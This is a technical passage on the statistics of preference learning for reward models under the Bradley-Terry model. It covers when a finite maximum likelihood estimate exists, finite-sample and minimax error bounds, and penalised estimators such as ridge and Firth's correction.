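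In their simulations with 4,000 observations, the boundary between success and failure closely followed this curve. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that a similar threshold exists for elliptical feature distributions, a wider family that includes the Gaussian.

For a reward model with 4,096 weights in its last layer, the Gaussian formula with s = 2 implies that a finite MLE requires about 12,000 comparisons. A production data set of 10,000 comparisons would almost certainly have no finite MLE. Real network features aren't Gaussian, so this is only a rough guide.

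These results are asymptotic, with s fixed. Chardon and colleagues prove a version for any n, d and s, again for Gaussian features, with s replaced by e ≈ 2.7 if it is smaller. If n is at least a constant times s(d + t), the MLE exists with probability at least 1 − e^(−t). For d ≥ 70 and t ≥ 1, if n is below a smaller constant times s(d + t), that probability is at most 1 − e^(−t). So the required n is of order sd. A second theorem shows that when n is far below this level, the probability of a finite estimate is exponentially small in √d, or smaller.

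The required number of comparisons grows in proportion to s because an answer provides little information about θ* when the outcome was nearly certain. With Gaussian features, the fraction of comparisons with log-odds between −1 and 1 is roughly 0.8/s for large s. So n comparisons include about n/s of these, and the estimate needs on the order of d of them. Once n is well above s, some answers will usually contradict θ*, but with many weights another direction may still agree with every answer, and then no finite estimate exists.

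Other feature distributions can require far more comparisons. Chardon and colleagues consider features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a person who cares about only one of them, with weight s. Every comparison has log-odds of s or −s, and each answer goes against the person's taste with probability below e^(−s). By adding up these probabilities, they show that the MLE exists with probability at most 10% when n is at most 0.1e^s. For s = 10, this threshold is about 2,200 comparisons, even if d is 2. If the same s is spread evenly over all d features, some comparisons have log-odds near 0, and the requirement is close to the Gaussian one as long as s is at most of order √d.

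Survey designers choose their questions, so they often can't assume that the compared pairs follow a random distribution. For rankings on a fixed graph, Bong and Rinaldo prove that Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√m if the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher information is at least 2 log(m)/n, where m is the number of options. With 100 options, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and log-odds up to 3, about 10,100 comparisons satisfy this, or just over two per pair. But this only guarantees that the probability of failure is at most 20%. Now suppose that pairs are selected for comparison at random and independently, and let q be the probability for the least likely pair. Han and colleagues show that a unique estimate exists with probability tending to 1 if score differences stay bounded and mq grows faster than (log m)², even if other pairs are much more likely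 to be compared.

For linear utilities and any fixed set of questions with an invertible Σ, Li and Xu prove that a unique, finite MLE exists with high probability if

n ≥ C · e^(3R) · μ · d^(3/2) · (log m)³.

Here C is an unspecified constant, R needs to bound only the log-odds under θ*, and μ is the coherence level. μ is at least 1 and is large when very few questions cover some direction. In the garden example, μ is 67, a third of n. It grows with each additional balcony question, so asking more of them does not help satisfy the condition. This is correct, because the estimate of the garden weight would still depend on one answer.

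The proof shows that, with high probability, the loss has a minimum in a small region around θ*, where its curvature is not yet close to zero. Li and Xu show that the condition is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. A design that repeats one lopsided question already needs a number of answers proportional to e^R, so some exponential factor is unavoidable for arbitrary designs, but the factor of 3 in the exponent may be avoidable.

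Their simulations, with 3,000 sets of answers per sample size, suggest that typical requirements are much lower:

| Questions | Weights d | Mostly no finite MLE | d^(3/2) | Finite MLE in nearly all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | n from 50 to 100 | 354 | before n = 354 |
| Synthetic | 70 | n from 70 to 140 | 586 | before n = 586 |
| Flight survey | 24 | n from 24 to 48 | 118 | by about n = 192 |

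The flight questions come from a survey of employees of the University of California, Davis. Each ticket has four features: price, carbon emissions, departure airport and whether the flight is non-stop. Each feature is multiplied by each of six terms for the respondent, such as age and a constant, so the model has 24 weights. Li and Xu fitted the weights to real answers, rescaled them so that the largest log-odds was 3, and simulated new answers. With 24 to 48 comparisons, almost every set of simulated answers lacked a finite MLE.

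With R = 3 and d = 24, the factors e^(3R) and d^(3/2) alone multiply to about 950,000, roughly 5,000 times the 192 comparisons that were enough in the simulation. The theorem is consistent with this result because it also covers badly chosen questions. But 192 is well above 24^(3/2), which is about 118, so d^(3/2) comparisons without the other factors is not a safe rule.

### What can replace the missing answers?

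Three common methods return a finite estimate even when the data are separated. The table shows how each treats the garden weight after the person has picked the garden once.

| Method | What it minimises | Garden weight |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained MLE | ℓ(θ) over vectors of length at most B | 4.9 if B = 5; 9.9 if B = 10 |
| Ridge | ℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² | 0.40 if nλ = 1; 1.63 if nλ = 0.1 |
| Firth's correction | ℓ(θ) − (1/2n) log det ∇²ℓ(θ) | 1.10 |

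These weights correspond to chances of picking the garden that range from 60% to more than 99%, all from the same single answer.

The constrained MLE, which Zhu and colleagues analyse, always exists because the allowed set is closed and bounded. If the data are separated, its length is exactly the bound B, since a small step along the separating direction from any shorter vector would lower the loss. The data then put no limit on the estimate's length, so B determines it. Bong and Rinaldo object that analysts rarely know a suitable bound in advance, and choosing a large B to be safe makes the estimate more extreme.

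Ridge penalises the squared length of θ, with strength λ > 0. Its minimiser is always unique, even when Σ is not invertible, and is also the most probable θ under a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/(nλ) for each weight. Where answers are missing, the estimate therefore relies on the assumption that weights are small, and it is zero in any direction that no question covers. The estimate also depends on the units. If an analyst records rent in euros instead of hundreds of euros, the same λ penalises the same taste 10,000 times less.

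Firth's correction subtracts a multiple of the log-determinant of the Hessian. When the weights are identifiable but θ grows without limit, the determinant tends to zero and the penalty to infinity, which keeps the estimate finite. If k garden questions all receive the answer "garden", the estimate is log(2k + 1), which is 1.10 for one question and 3.04 for ten. This is the same as adding half an answer for the garden and half an answer against it. With several weights, the correction adds the equivalent of d imaginary answers in total, half of them for each side, and spreads them according to how strongly each comparison influences the fit. An analyst doesn't have to choose B or λ, and changing units leaves the predicted probabilities the same.

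The corrected loss is generally not convex, and if Σ is not invertible, the determinant is zero everywhere, so the method is undefined. Li and Xu still favour this method for small samples because its error was more stable in their simulations. Methods that correct the MLE after fitting can't replace it. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that two such corrections for models with many weights don't apply on the side of the Candès–Sur threshold where the MLE is infinite.

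A finite estimate can still be uninformative. Li and Xu stress that when the data are separated, the size of the estimate in the runaway direction depends mainly on the strength of the added constraint or penalty. An analyst can check this by changing B or λ and refitting. If a weight moves almost as far as the new setting allows, the answers have not determined it. The direct remedy is to ask more questions whose options differ in that direction, preferably ones where the choice is close.

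## How far can the estimate be from the truth?

The Fisher information predicts the size of the error θ̂ − θ* in large samples, but it gives no guarantee for any particular number of comparisons n. For each n, a finite-sample bound gives a number that the size of the error exceeds with probability at most δ, where δ is a small probability that the analyst picks, say 5%. The bound has to hold in the worst case the assumptions allow, so it is usually well above the typical error.

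### Two earlier results

Shah and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for the ranking model, where d is the number of options. If no two scores differ by more than R, their theorem implies for the Bradley-Terry model that

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ²) √(td/n) with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for any t ≥ 1,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The theorem also covers other response curves, including Thurstone's, and one of the two factors of 1/γ is the cost of that generality. A proof specific to the logistic curve needs only one.

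Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, extended the theory to options with features, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. In their model, people compare two options only on the features that stand out. The ordinary linear utility is the special case where people use every feature. If the analyst draws pairs uniformly at random and n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ

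‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C (e^R/κ) √((β²d + β√d) log(4d/δ)/n).

This bounds the Euclidean length of the error. κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over all pairs of options, and β is the largest absolute entry of any feature difference. If κ is zero, the weights are not identifiable and the bound doesn't apply. If κ is small but positive, the bound is large, and so is the number of comparisons needed before it applies.

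### The bound for linear utilities

Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the Σ-seminorm instead, which removes κ. Their Lemma 3.1 states that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here I is the identity matrix, and the norm on the left is defined by ‖v‖²_{Σ+λI} = ‖v‖²_Σ + λ‖v‖². When λ is close to zero, the left side is approximately the root-mean-square error in predicted log-odds over the compared pairs. The estimate θ̂ is the constrained MLE, which minimises the loss over vectors of length at most B. If several vectors minimise the loss, the bound holds for each of them. The paper also requires the weights to sum to zero. That condition makes sense for rankings but not for the weights on rent and commute, and the proof doesn't use it.

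Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. Greater confidence raises the bound only slightly, because log(1/δ) is added to d. With 50 weights, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the explicit version of the bound, derived below, by 12%. In the result for rankings, the confidence term t multiplies d, so the same change raises the bound by 52%.

The two results for options with features also differ in how much their bounds grow when the questions cover some direction poorly. Lemma 3.1 bounds the error in the Σ-seminorm, and dividing that bound by the square root of Σ's smallest eigenvalue gives a bound on the error's ordinary length. If the questions cover the weakest direction 100 times less well, so that this eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, the bound from Lemma 3.1 grows by a factor of 10, while Bower and Balzano's grows by a factor of 100.

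### The proof

We write Δ for the error θ̂ − θ* and assume for now that Σ is invertible and λ is zero. The proof has four steps and follows Shah and colleagues' proof for rankings.

It starts with the curvature of the loss. By Taylor's theorem, some point θ̃ on the line between θ* and θ̂ satisfies

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*) − ∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀΔ = ½ Δᵀ∇²ℓ(θ̃)Δ ≥ (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ.

The inequality holds because θ̃ also has length at most B. Its log-odds on the compared pairs therefore stay within R, and every answer has variance at least γ. The proof needs bounded log-odds at this step because otherwise the loss could be almost flat between θ* and θ̂, and two very different vectors could fit almost equally well.

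The next step compares how well the two vectors fit. Since θ̂ minimises the loss over a set that contains θ*, ℓ(θ̂) is at most ℓ(θ*), and so

(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀΔ.

This argument assumes that θ* has length at most B. If the analyst sets B too low, θ* lies outside the set and the argument fails. The minimisation doesn't have to be exact. If the software stops at a loss within ε of the minimum, the final bound grows by at most √(2ε/γ), which is 0.004 for ε = 10⁻⁶ and R = 2.

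The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the gradient from the error:

−∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀΔ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{Σ⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_Σ, where ‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) is the dual norm.

This is pure algebra and involves no assumption about people's answers. Dividing both sides by ‖Δ‖_Σ gives

‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (2/γ) ‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The error is now at most a multiple of the gradient at the true utility vector, which depends only on the noise in the answers. Let Vᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ, with pᵢ computed at θ*, and let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature differences. The gradient is −XᵀV/n, and since Σ = XᵀX/n,

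‖∇ℓ(θ*)‖²_{Σ⁻¹} = VᵀPV/n, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

P projects a vector of n numbers onto the d-dimensional space of patterns that a linear utility can produce on these questions. Only the part of the noise that lies in this space can cause error in the estimate. Each Vᵢ has variance at most 1/4, so the expected squared length of this part is at most d/4, however large n is. This is why the bound contains d/n.

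To turn the average into a guarantee, the last step uses a 2012 inequality by Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Tong Zhang for quadratic forms in independent noise. Given pᵢ, the value of Vᵢ is either 1 − pᵢ or −pᵢ, so it lies in an interval of length 1. For noise of this kind the inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

VᵀPV ≤ ¼ (d + 2√(dt) + 2t).

The argument makes three assumptions. First, the answers are independent. Otherwise their noise could add up instead of cancelling. Second, the model is correct, so each Vᵢ has mean zero. Otherwise the gradient at θ* has a systematic part that doesn't shrink as n grows. Third, the analyst fixes the questions before seeing the answers. Otherwise P depends on V. The questions can be random, since the argument applies to whichever ones come up. Choosing each question based on earlier answers requires a different proof, and according to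 Zhu and colleagues, the guarantees for such adaptive settings have slightly worse logarithmic factors.

### The explicit constants

Combining the last two steps and setting t = log(1/δ) gives a bound without an unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (1/γ) √((d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/n).

The 2 in 2/γ has cancelled with the square root of the 1/4.

A small example shows how much each step loosens the bound. Suppose a person whose true balcony weight is 1 answers 100 questions about balconies, and the analyst allows weights between −2 and 2, so R is 2 and γ is 0.105. The person is expected to pick the balcony about 73 times but picks it 80 times. The gradient at the true weight has size 0.069, so the first three steps guarantee an error of at most 2 × 0.069/0.105 ≈ 1.31. The actual error is log(80/20) − 1 ≈ 0.39. Part of the gap comes from using the smallest variance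 in the allowed range, 0.105, when the variance between the true weight and the estimate is between 0.16 and 0.20. The last step allows for a surplus of 16 balcony choices instead of the actual 7, which raises the bound to 3.1 for δ = 5%.

The factor of 2 is avoidable. At the minimum of a convex loss over a convex set, moving towards another allowed vector can't reduce the loss to first order, so ∇ℓ(θ̂)ᵀΔ ≤ 0. The difference ∇ℓ(θ̂) − ∇ℓ(θ*), multiplied by Δ, is at least γ‖Δ‖²_Σ. Together these give

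γ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀΔ,

which halves the explicit bound. It also repairs a slip in the published proof. Zhu and colleagues leave out Taylor's factor of ½ in the curvature step, so their curvature inequality is false as written, but the inequality they derive from it is this one, which is true. Since their C is unspecified, the slip has no effect on the lemma in any case.

The proof uses only the mean and range of each answer, so it also works for graded answers, such as 0.7 for "probably the first" instead of 0 or 1. The bound still holds if the grades are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have the Bradley-Terry probability as their mean.

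### What λ does

The version of the bound with λ takes one more line. Both θ̂ and θ* have length at most B, so Δ has length at most 2B, and

‖Δ‖²_{Σ+λI} = ‖Δ‖²_Σ + λ‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖²_Σ + 4λB².

Because 2√(dt) is at most d + t, the explicit bound on ‖Δ‖²_Σ is at most 3(d + t)/(γ²n). The lemma therefore holds with C = 2.

This derivation also shows that the λ term contains no information from the answers. It restates the assumption that both vectors have length at most B. It makes the matrix Σ + λI invertible, so that an analyst can use the bound for directions that the questions cover badly or not at all.

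According to Zhu and colleagues, λ can be zero if Σ is invertible, or if every allowed θ is orthogonal to every direction in which Σ is zero. The second condition holds for rankings on a connected graph when the scores sum to zero. Neither condition is needed to bound the error on the compared pairs alone. If Σ is not invertible, P still projects the noise onto the patterns that a linear utility can produce. The dimension of that space is the rank r of Σ, which is less than d, and the proof still works with r in place of d and λ = 0. In the earlier example where every question trades rent against commute in the same proportion, r is 1. The bound then limits the error in predicted answers to such questions, but it does not rule out that the tenant likes paying rent.

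If λ is a fixed positive number, the right side of the lemma never falls below CB√λ, however many answers the analyst collects. The paper suggests a λ that shrinks with n,

λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n),

which makes the two terms under the square root equal. The whole bound then tends to zero at the usual rate. But the left side also gives less and less weight to the directions that Σ misses. In such a direction, dividing by √λ leaves a limit of √2·CB on the error. With C = 2 that is 2.8B, worse than the 2B that held before anyone answered a question.

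### A later bound without λB²

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that the right side of Lemma 3.1 doesn't tend to zero when λ is fixed. Their alternative for linear utilities has explicit constants:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ a₀/a₁.

| Symbol | Definition | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ζ | smallest variance of an answer over the compared pairs and all allowed θ | the same as γ |
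| α | smallest eigenvalue of Σ | coverage of the weakest direction |
| a₀ | √((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n) | noise in the answers |
| a₁ | ζα/(λ + α) | curvature, reduced to account for λ |

When λ is zero, a₁ equals γ and the bound is the explicit one above, with log(2/δ) in place of log(1/δ). The extra 2 comes from splitting δ between two random events, the second of which matters only for utilities that are nonlinear in their weights. With 50 weights and δ = 5%, the extra 2 makes the bound 2.5% larger. Chen and colleagues also drop the ½ from Taylor's theorem, but they treat the noise as if it could range over an interval of length 2, so their final figure is valid.

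For positive λ, the bound replaces λB² with a factor of (λ + α)/α. It tends to zero as n grows, as long as α stays above zero. Whether it is tighter at a given n depends on α. If one direction has little coverage, α is small and the factor can be enormous, whereas the λB² term in Lemma 3.1 stays the same. The factor is also larger than it has to be. Since ‖Δ‖² is at most ‖Δ‖²_Σ/α,

‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ √((λ + α)/α) · ‖Δ‖_Σ.

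With λ = 9α, this multiplies the explicit bound by 3.2 instead of 10.

If α is zero, the error still can't exceed 2B, because Chen and colleagues restrict θ to length at most B. This contradicts their argument that the error can then grow without limit in some direction, making every error bound meaningless, including the one in Lemma 3.1. The lemma remains true when α is zero, though in the uncovered direction it adds nothing to the restriction on θ.

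Their paper is mainly about nonlinear utilities, such as reward models where developers train the whole network. For these, an extension of Lemma 3.1 by Zhu and colleagues has extra terms that stay positive however large n is. Chen and colleagues remove these terms, provided B is below a threshold. If their limits on the network's derivatives stay fixed, that threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. For a network with millions of parameters, the theorem would then cover only a tiny region of parameter space.

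### LB or 2LB?

Lemma 3.1 appears in print with

γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)).

Its proof correctly has 2LB in both exponents, because the assumptions allow log-odds of up to 2LB. The paper also has 2LB in its theorem on splitting rankings into pairs and an equivalent expression in its theorem on nonlinear rewards. Shah and colleagues likewise take the curvature over a range twice as wide as their limit on a single score.

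The difference is too large for the constant C to absorb:

| LB | 1/γ as printed | 1/γ in the proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 56.6 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 22.1 | 405 | 18 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,028 | 146 |

At LB = 2, the printed formula gives a bound about one-sixth as large as the proof supports. With the correct formula, reaching the same bound takes about 35 times as many comparisons.

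The printed lemma might still be true. In large samples, the mean squared error in the Σ-seminorm is at most about d/(γn), so the typical error grows with 1/√γ rather than 1/γ. For log-odds of up to 2LB, 1/√γ equals e^(LB) + e^(−LB), which is 2 less than the printed 1/γ. The large-sample error is therefore consistent with the printed lemma, but the proof doesn't establish the lemma for every n.

An analyst who has the feature differences should use neither figure. The largest log-odds that any θ of length at most B can give a pair with feature difference x is B‖x‖, so R is B times the length of the longest feature difference in the data. This can be far smaller than 2LB, because L depends on where the features have their zero point, which has no effect on the differences or on anyone's answers. The two flats from the first example have feature vectors (9, 4) and (11, 2), so L is about 11.2,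 but their difference has length only 2.8. With B = 1, the formula gives 1/γ ≈ 5 billion using 2LB and 19 using R.

### Rankings of several responses

Raters often rank several responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. OpenAI's method for InstructGPT splits each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to all of them. The pairs within a ranking aren't independent, since a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. The pairwise bound therefore doesn't apply with n as the number of pairs.

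Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as Lemma 3.1 for this method, where n is the number of rankings and Σ averages over all the pairs. With K = 9, each ranking supplies 36 pairs but adds only one to n. Treating the pairs as independent would make the bound six times too small.

The alternative is to maximise the exact likelihood of each full ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. The paper's bound for this estimator is worse by a factor of K², or 81 for nine options, and its γ is smaller too. Yet the exact method is more accurate in large samples. It also had a smaller error in simulations with three weights and up to 500 rankings of four or nine options, and its advantage was larger with nine. The paper attributes the worse bound to a loose analysis, so a smaller upper bound does not show that an estimator is better.

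Comparing long sequences of actions weakens the guarantee even more. If the utility of a sequence is the sum of the utilities of its H steps, the log-odds can reach 2HLB, so 1/γ grows exponentially with H.

### A simulation of convergence

Zhu and colleagues also checked the convergence of the pairwise estimate in a simulation. The four options had features (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the true weights were (−1, 0.1, 0.9). All but one of the n comparisons were between the first two options, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison was between the second and third options, which differ only in the first feature. No comparison involved the third feature. They varied n from 10 to 500 and ran the simulation 100 times at each value. The error in the Σ-seminorm converged towards zero, as the lemma predicts.

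In this design, the squared seminorm of the error is

‖Δ‖²_Σ = Δ₁²/n + (1 − 1/n)Δ₂².

The estimate of the second weight improves with n, but the estimate of the first never does, because it depends on a single answer at every sample size. With B = 2 its error can be as large as 3, but this adds at most 3/√n to the seminorm, or 0.13 at n = 500. The seminorm error would therefore converge even if the first weight always had the wrong sign. In the same simulation, the option with the highest fitted utility was often a poor choice. The experiment also tests only the bound's dependence on n. It uses three weights throughout, and the true log-odds on the compared pairs are only 0.1 and −1, so it provides no evidence on how the error grows with d or 1/γ.

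## Could another estimator do better?

The bounds so far limit the error of one estimator, the MLE. A different method might estimate the utilities more accurately from the same answers. To rule this out, we need a lower bound, a level of error that no estimator can beat.

Such a bound can't hold for each θ* separately. An estimator that ignores the answers and always returns (−0.4, −0.6) has no error for the flat-hunter in the first example, but a large error for most other people. Statisticians therefore judge an estimator by its risk, the expected squared error, at the worst θ* that the assumptions allow. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve.

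### Utility vectors that the answers can't separate

Suppose two flat-hunters have balcony weights of 1 and 1.2, and each answers 100 questions in which only the first flat has a balcony. We expect them to choose the flat with the balcony 73 and 77 times respectively, but chance typically moves each count by about 4. We therefore can't reliably tell from a single count which person produced it. An estimator that always came within 0.1 of the true weight would let us tell, so no such estimator exists.

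The general argument measures how different the answers are under two utility vectors θ₁ and θ₂. For one comparison with log-odds a under θ₁ and b under θ₂, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two answer distributions is at most (a − b)²/8, because an answer's variance never exceeds 1/4. The divergences of independent answers add up, so for all n answers

KL ≤ (n/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²_Σ.

Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that θ₁ and θ₂ give to any event:

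TV ≤ √(KL/2) ≤ (√n/4) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖_Σ.

If the two vectors are 2/√n apart in the Σ-seminorm, the total variation distance between the distributions of answers they produce is at most 1/2. Any rule for guessing which vector produced the answers is then wrong at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two. So every estimator must, for at least one of the two vectors, miss by 1/√n or more with probability at least 1/4.

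This gives a squared error of order 1/n. To bring in the number of weights, Li and Xu set up one such choice in each of d directions. Let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvectors of Σ, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, and consider the 2^d vectors

±h₁/√(λ₁n) ± h₂/√(λ₂n) ± … ± h_d/√(λ_dn).

Flipping one sign moves the vector by 2/√n in the Σ-seminorm, so any estimator gets each sign wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. Each wrong sign adds at least 1/n to the squared seminorm of the error, so the average squared error is at least d/(4n). Some of the vectors may produce log-odds beyond R. Leaving those out lowers the bound to d/(8n), provided n is large enough that they are rare.

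### How close is the MLE to the limit?

For rankings, Shah and colleagues proved that the minimax risk in the squared seminorm is of order d/n and that the constrained MLE achieves this rate. The rate is the same for every connected comparison graph once n is large enough. The earlier *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) had left a gap between the rate it proved for the MLE and the lower bound. For linear utilities, the sign argument above gives the lower bound, and the explicit upper bound in the previous section matches it.

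The upper and lower bounds match only in how they grow with d and n. The proof of the explicit bound, in its halved form, limits the expected squared error to d/(4γ²n). That is about 180 times the lower bound of d/(8n) when R is 2, and about 45,000 times when R is 5. Some growth with R is unavoidable, because perfectly consistent answers put no upper limit on a weight. Li and Xu prove that without a limit on the log-odds, every estimator has infinite worst-case risk when error is measured in ordinary squared length. The rate d/n doesn't show how fast the best possible error grows with R.

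The Cramér-Rao bound is a sharper benchmark for a particular θ*. It applies to locally unbiased estimators, whose average equals the true vector at θ* and, to first order, near it. For a single weight, the derivative of the log-likelihood has variance nI(θ*) and covariance 1 with any such estimator, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the estimator's variance is at least 1/(nI(θ*)). With d weights, the estimator's covariance matrix is at least I(θ*)⁻¹/n. The MLE has this covariance in large samples, so in the limit no unbiased estimator has a smaller covariance.

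In the squared seminorm, the Cramér-Rao bound ranges from 4d/n, when every choice is an even split, to d/(γn), when every log-odds is at the limit R. The lower figure is 32 times the minimax bound of d/(8n), partly because the sign argument uses crude constants. But the Cramér-Rao bound applies only to unbiased estimators, while the minimax bound also covers biased ones, including ridge, Firth's correction and, at any finite n, the MLE itself.

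Negahban and colleagues proposed Rank Centrality, which ranks options using a random walk instead of maximising a likelihood. The walk goes from option to option, moving more often to options that beat the current one, and each option's score is how often the walk visits it. In their simulations, Rank Centrality's error was effectively identical to the MLE's, and both matched the Cramér-Rao bound.

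### From predictions to weights

An analyst who wants the weights themselves, and not just predictions for the compared pairs, needs a bound on the ordinary length of the error. The easy route is to divide the squared seminorm by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which turns the rate d/n into

d/(λ_min n).

The sign argument suggests that this is too pessimistic. A wrong sign in direction j adds 1/(λⱼn) to the squared length of the error, and summing over the directions gives Li and Xu's lower bound. For some allowed θ*, every estimator has

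E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≥ (1/8n)(1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_d) = tr(Σ⁻¹)/(8n),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The bound holds once n is at least 4μd log(4m)/R², where m is the number of options and μ is the coherence level, defined below. Rare disasters don't explain it, because the squared error is at least half this large with probability at least 1/15.

The trace never exceeds d/λ_min, and the two are equal only if the questions cover every direction equally well. Suppose there are 50 weights, 49 directions have eigenvalue 1, and the last has eigenvalue 1/49. The trace is 49 + 49 = 98, while d/λ_min is 50 × 49 = 2,450, which is 25 times larger. If all choices are close to even splits, the large-sample mean squared error of the MLE is 4 × 98/n, so about 3,900 comparisons bring it down to 0.1. The conversion from the seminorm would give 98,000, because it allows for the whole error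 lying in the weak direction. In fact, noise spreads evenly over all 50 directions, and only the one-fiftieth of it in the weak direction is magnified.

Shah and colleagues found the same gap for rankings. When people compare each option only with its neighbours in a chain, their results place the best possible squared error between order d³/n and order d⁴/n. They conjectured that the trace gives the right rate in general, with the pseudoinverse replacing Σ⁻¹ because Σ is not invertible for rankings. For the chain, the trace is about d³/6. As part of their evidence, they proved that the trace divided by n is the optimal rate when people report the difference in utility as a number with normally distributed noise. If the conjecture holds, numerical answers improve the error by at most a constant factor over simple choices, even though a choice supplies at most one bit.

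Li and Xu's theorem proves the lower half of the conjecture. They also show that, with enough comparisons, the squared error of the MLE is at most of order tr(I(θ*)⁻¹) log d/n with high probability. This upper bound matches the lower bound up to log d and a factor that depends on R.

### The worst compared pair

The seminorm averages over all comparisons, so it can hide a bad prediction for one of them. The coherence level measures this risk:

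μ = (1/d) · max over compared pairs of xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over the n comparisons is exactly d, so μ is at least 1. It equals 1 when the questions cover all directions evenly, as with 100 balcony questions and 100 rent questions. When we add the single garden question, its xᵀΣ⁻¹x is 201, which gives the earlier μ of 67.

Li and Xu prove that for some allowed θ*, every estimator has a squared error in log-odds of at least

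min(μd/n, R²)

on its worst compared pair, with probability at least 1/4. The proof uses two vectors again. If x is the pair with the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x, then moving θ in the direction Σ⁻¹x changes the log-odds of that pair as much as possible for a given distance in the Σ-seminorm. A move of length 2/√n changes them by 2√(μd/n), and we already know that the answers can't reliably separate vectors this close together.

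In the garden example, μd/n is 1 however many balcony questions the analyst adds. So if R is at least 1, no estimator can guarantee the garden log-odds to within 1 with more than 75% confidence. But when μ is 1, the lower bound for the worst pair is of order d/n, the same as for the average.

### Why the MLE can be slow to reach the optimum

The MLE reaches these rates only when n is large enough, and a finite estimate can exist well before that. Li and Xu explain the delay by splitting the error into three parts:

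θ̂ − θ* = linear noise + second-order bias + remainder.

The linear noise is −I(θ*)⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*), the term behind the classical large-sample result. It averages to zero and has exactly the covariance in the Cramér-Rao bound. The second-order bias is

−(1/2n) I(θ*)⁻¹ Σᵢ vᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) xᵢ, with vᵢ = xᵢᵀI(θ*)⁻¹xᵢ/n.

Here vᵢ is roughly the variance of the estimated log-odds for comparison i, and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) is the curvature of the logistic curve at that point. The bias arises because the curve flattens towards 0 and 1. If a person usually picks the first option, overestimating the log-odds changes the predicted probability less than underestimating them by the same amount. The MLE must match the observed totals, so its estimates are biased towards extreme values. For a single log-odds, the formula reduces to the one given earlier.

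The bias shrinks like 1/n and the noise like 1/√n, so the noise eventually dominates, at a sample size that depends on d. Ignoring constants, R and μ, the noise in any one direction has size 1/√n in the norm defined by the Fisher information. The bias is a fixed vector of size up to d/n, and all of it can point in one direction. So the bias is guaranteed to be no larger than the noise in every direction only when d/n ≤ 1/√n, or equivalently n ≥ d².

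With 100 weights, for example, d^(3/2) is 1,000 and d² is 10,000. At 1,000 comparisons, the noise in the log-odds of a pair is of order √(d/n) ≈ 0.3, but the bias can be of order d^(3/2)/n = 1. At 10,000 comparisons, both are of order 0.1. In the seminorm, which averages over all directions, the total noise is of order √(d/n), and the bias is not a problem once n exceeds d.

For the ordinary length of the error, the requirement lies between these extremes. Li and Xu state it in terms of the effective rank r, the trace of I(θ*)⁻¹ divided by its largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the number of directions that share the total error. Ignoring the same factors and logarithms, the MLE reaches the optimal rate when n is at least of order max(d^(3/2), d²/r). If all directions have similar errors, r is close to d, and order d^(3/2) comparisons suffice. If one weak direction dominates, r is close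 to 1, and the condition rises to order d². The smallest eigenvalue of I(θ*) affects the condition only through r, so a nearly uncovered direction increases the best possible error but doesn't by itself push the number of comparisons needed to attain it beyond order d².

These conditions are sufficient, but Li and Xu don't show that the MLE always needs so many comparisons. For a given design, the bias can be much smaller than the worst case. In their calculations with 50 weights and evenly covered directions, the bias equals the Cramér-Rao error at about 17 comparisons, which is too few for a finite estimate anyway. When one direction is weak and θ* lies mostly along it, the two are equal at roughly 230 comparisons.

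### Does Firth's correction do better?

Firth's correction was designed to remove the leading bias, and it also keeps the estimate finite when the data are separated. Li and Xu compared it with the MLE in the difficult 50-weight setting described earlier. The pool of candidate questions there has an effective rank of 2, so the theory allows for a requirement close to d² = 2,500.

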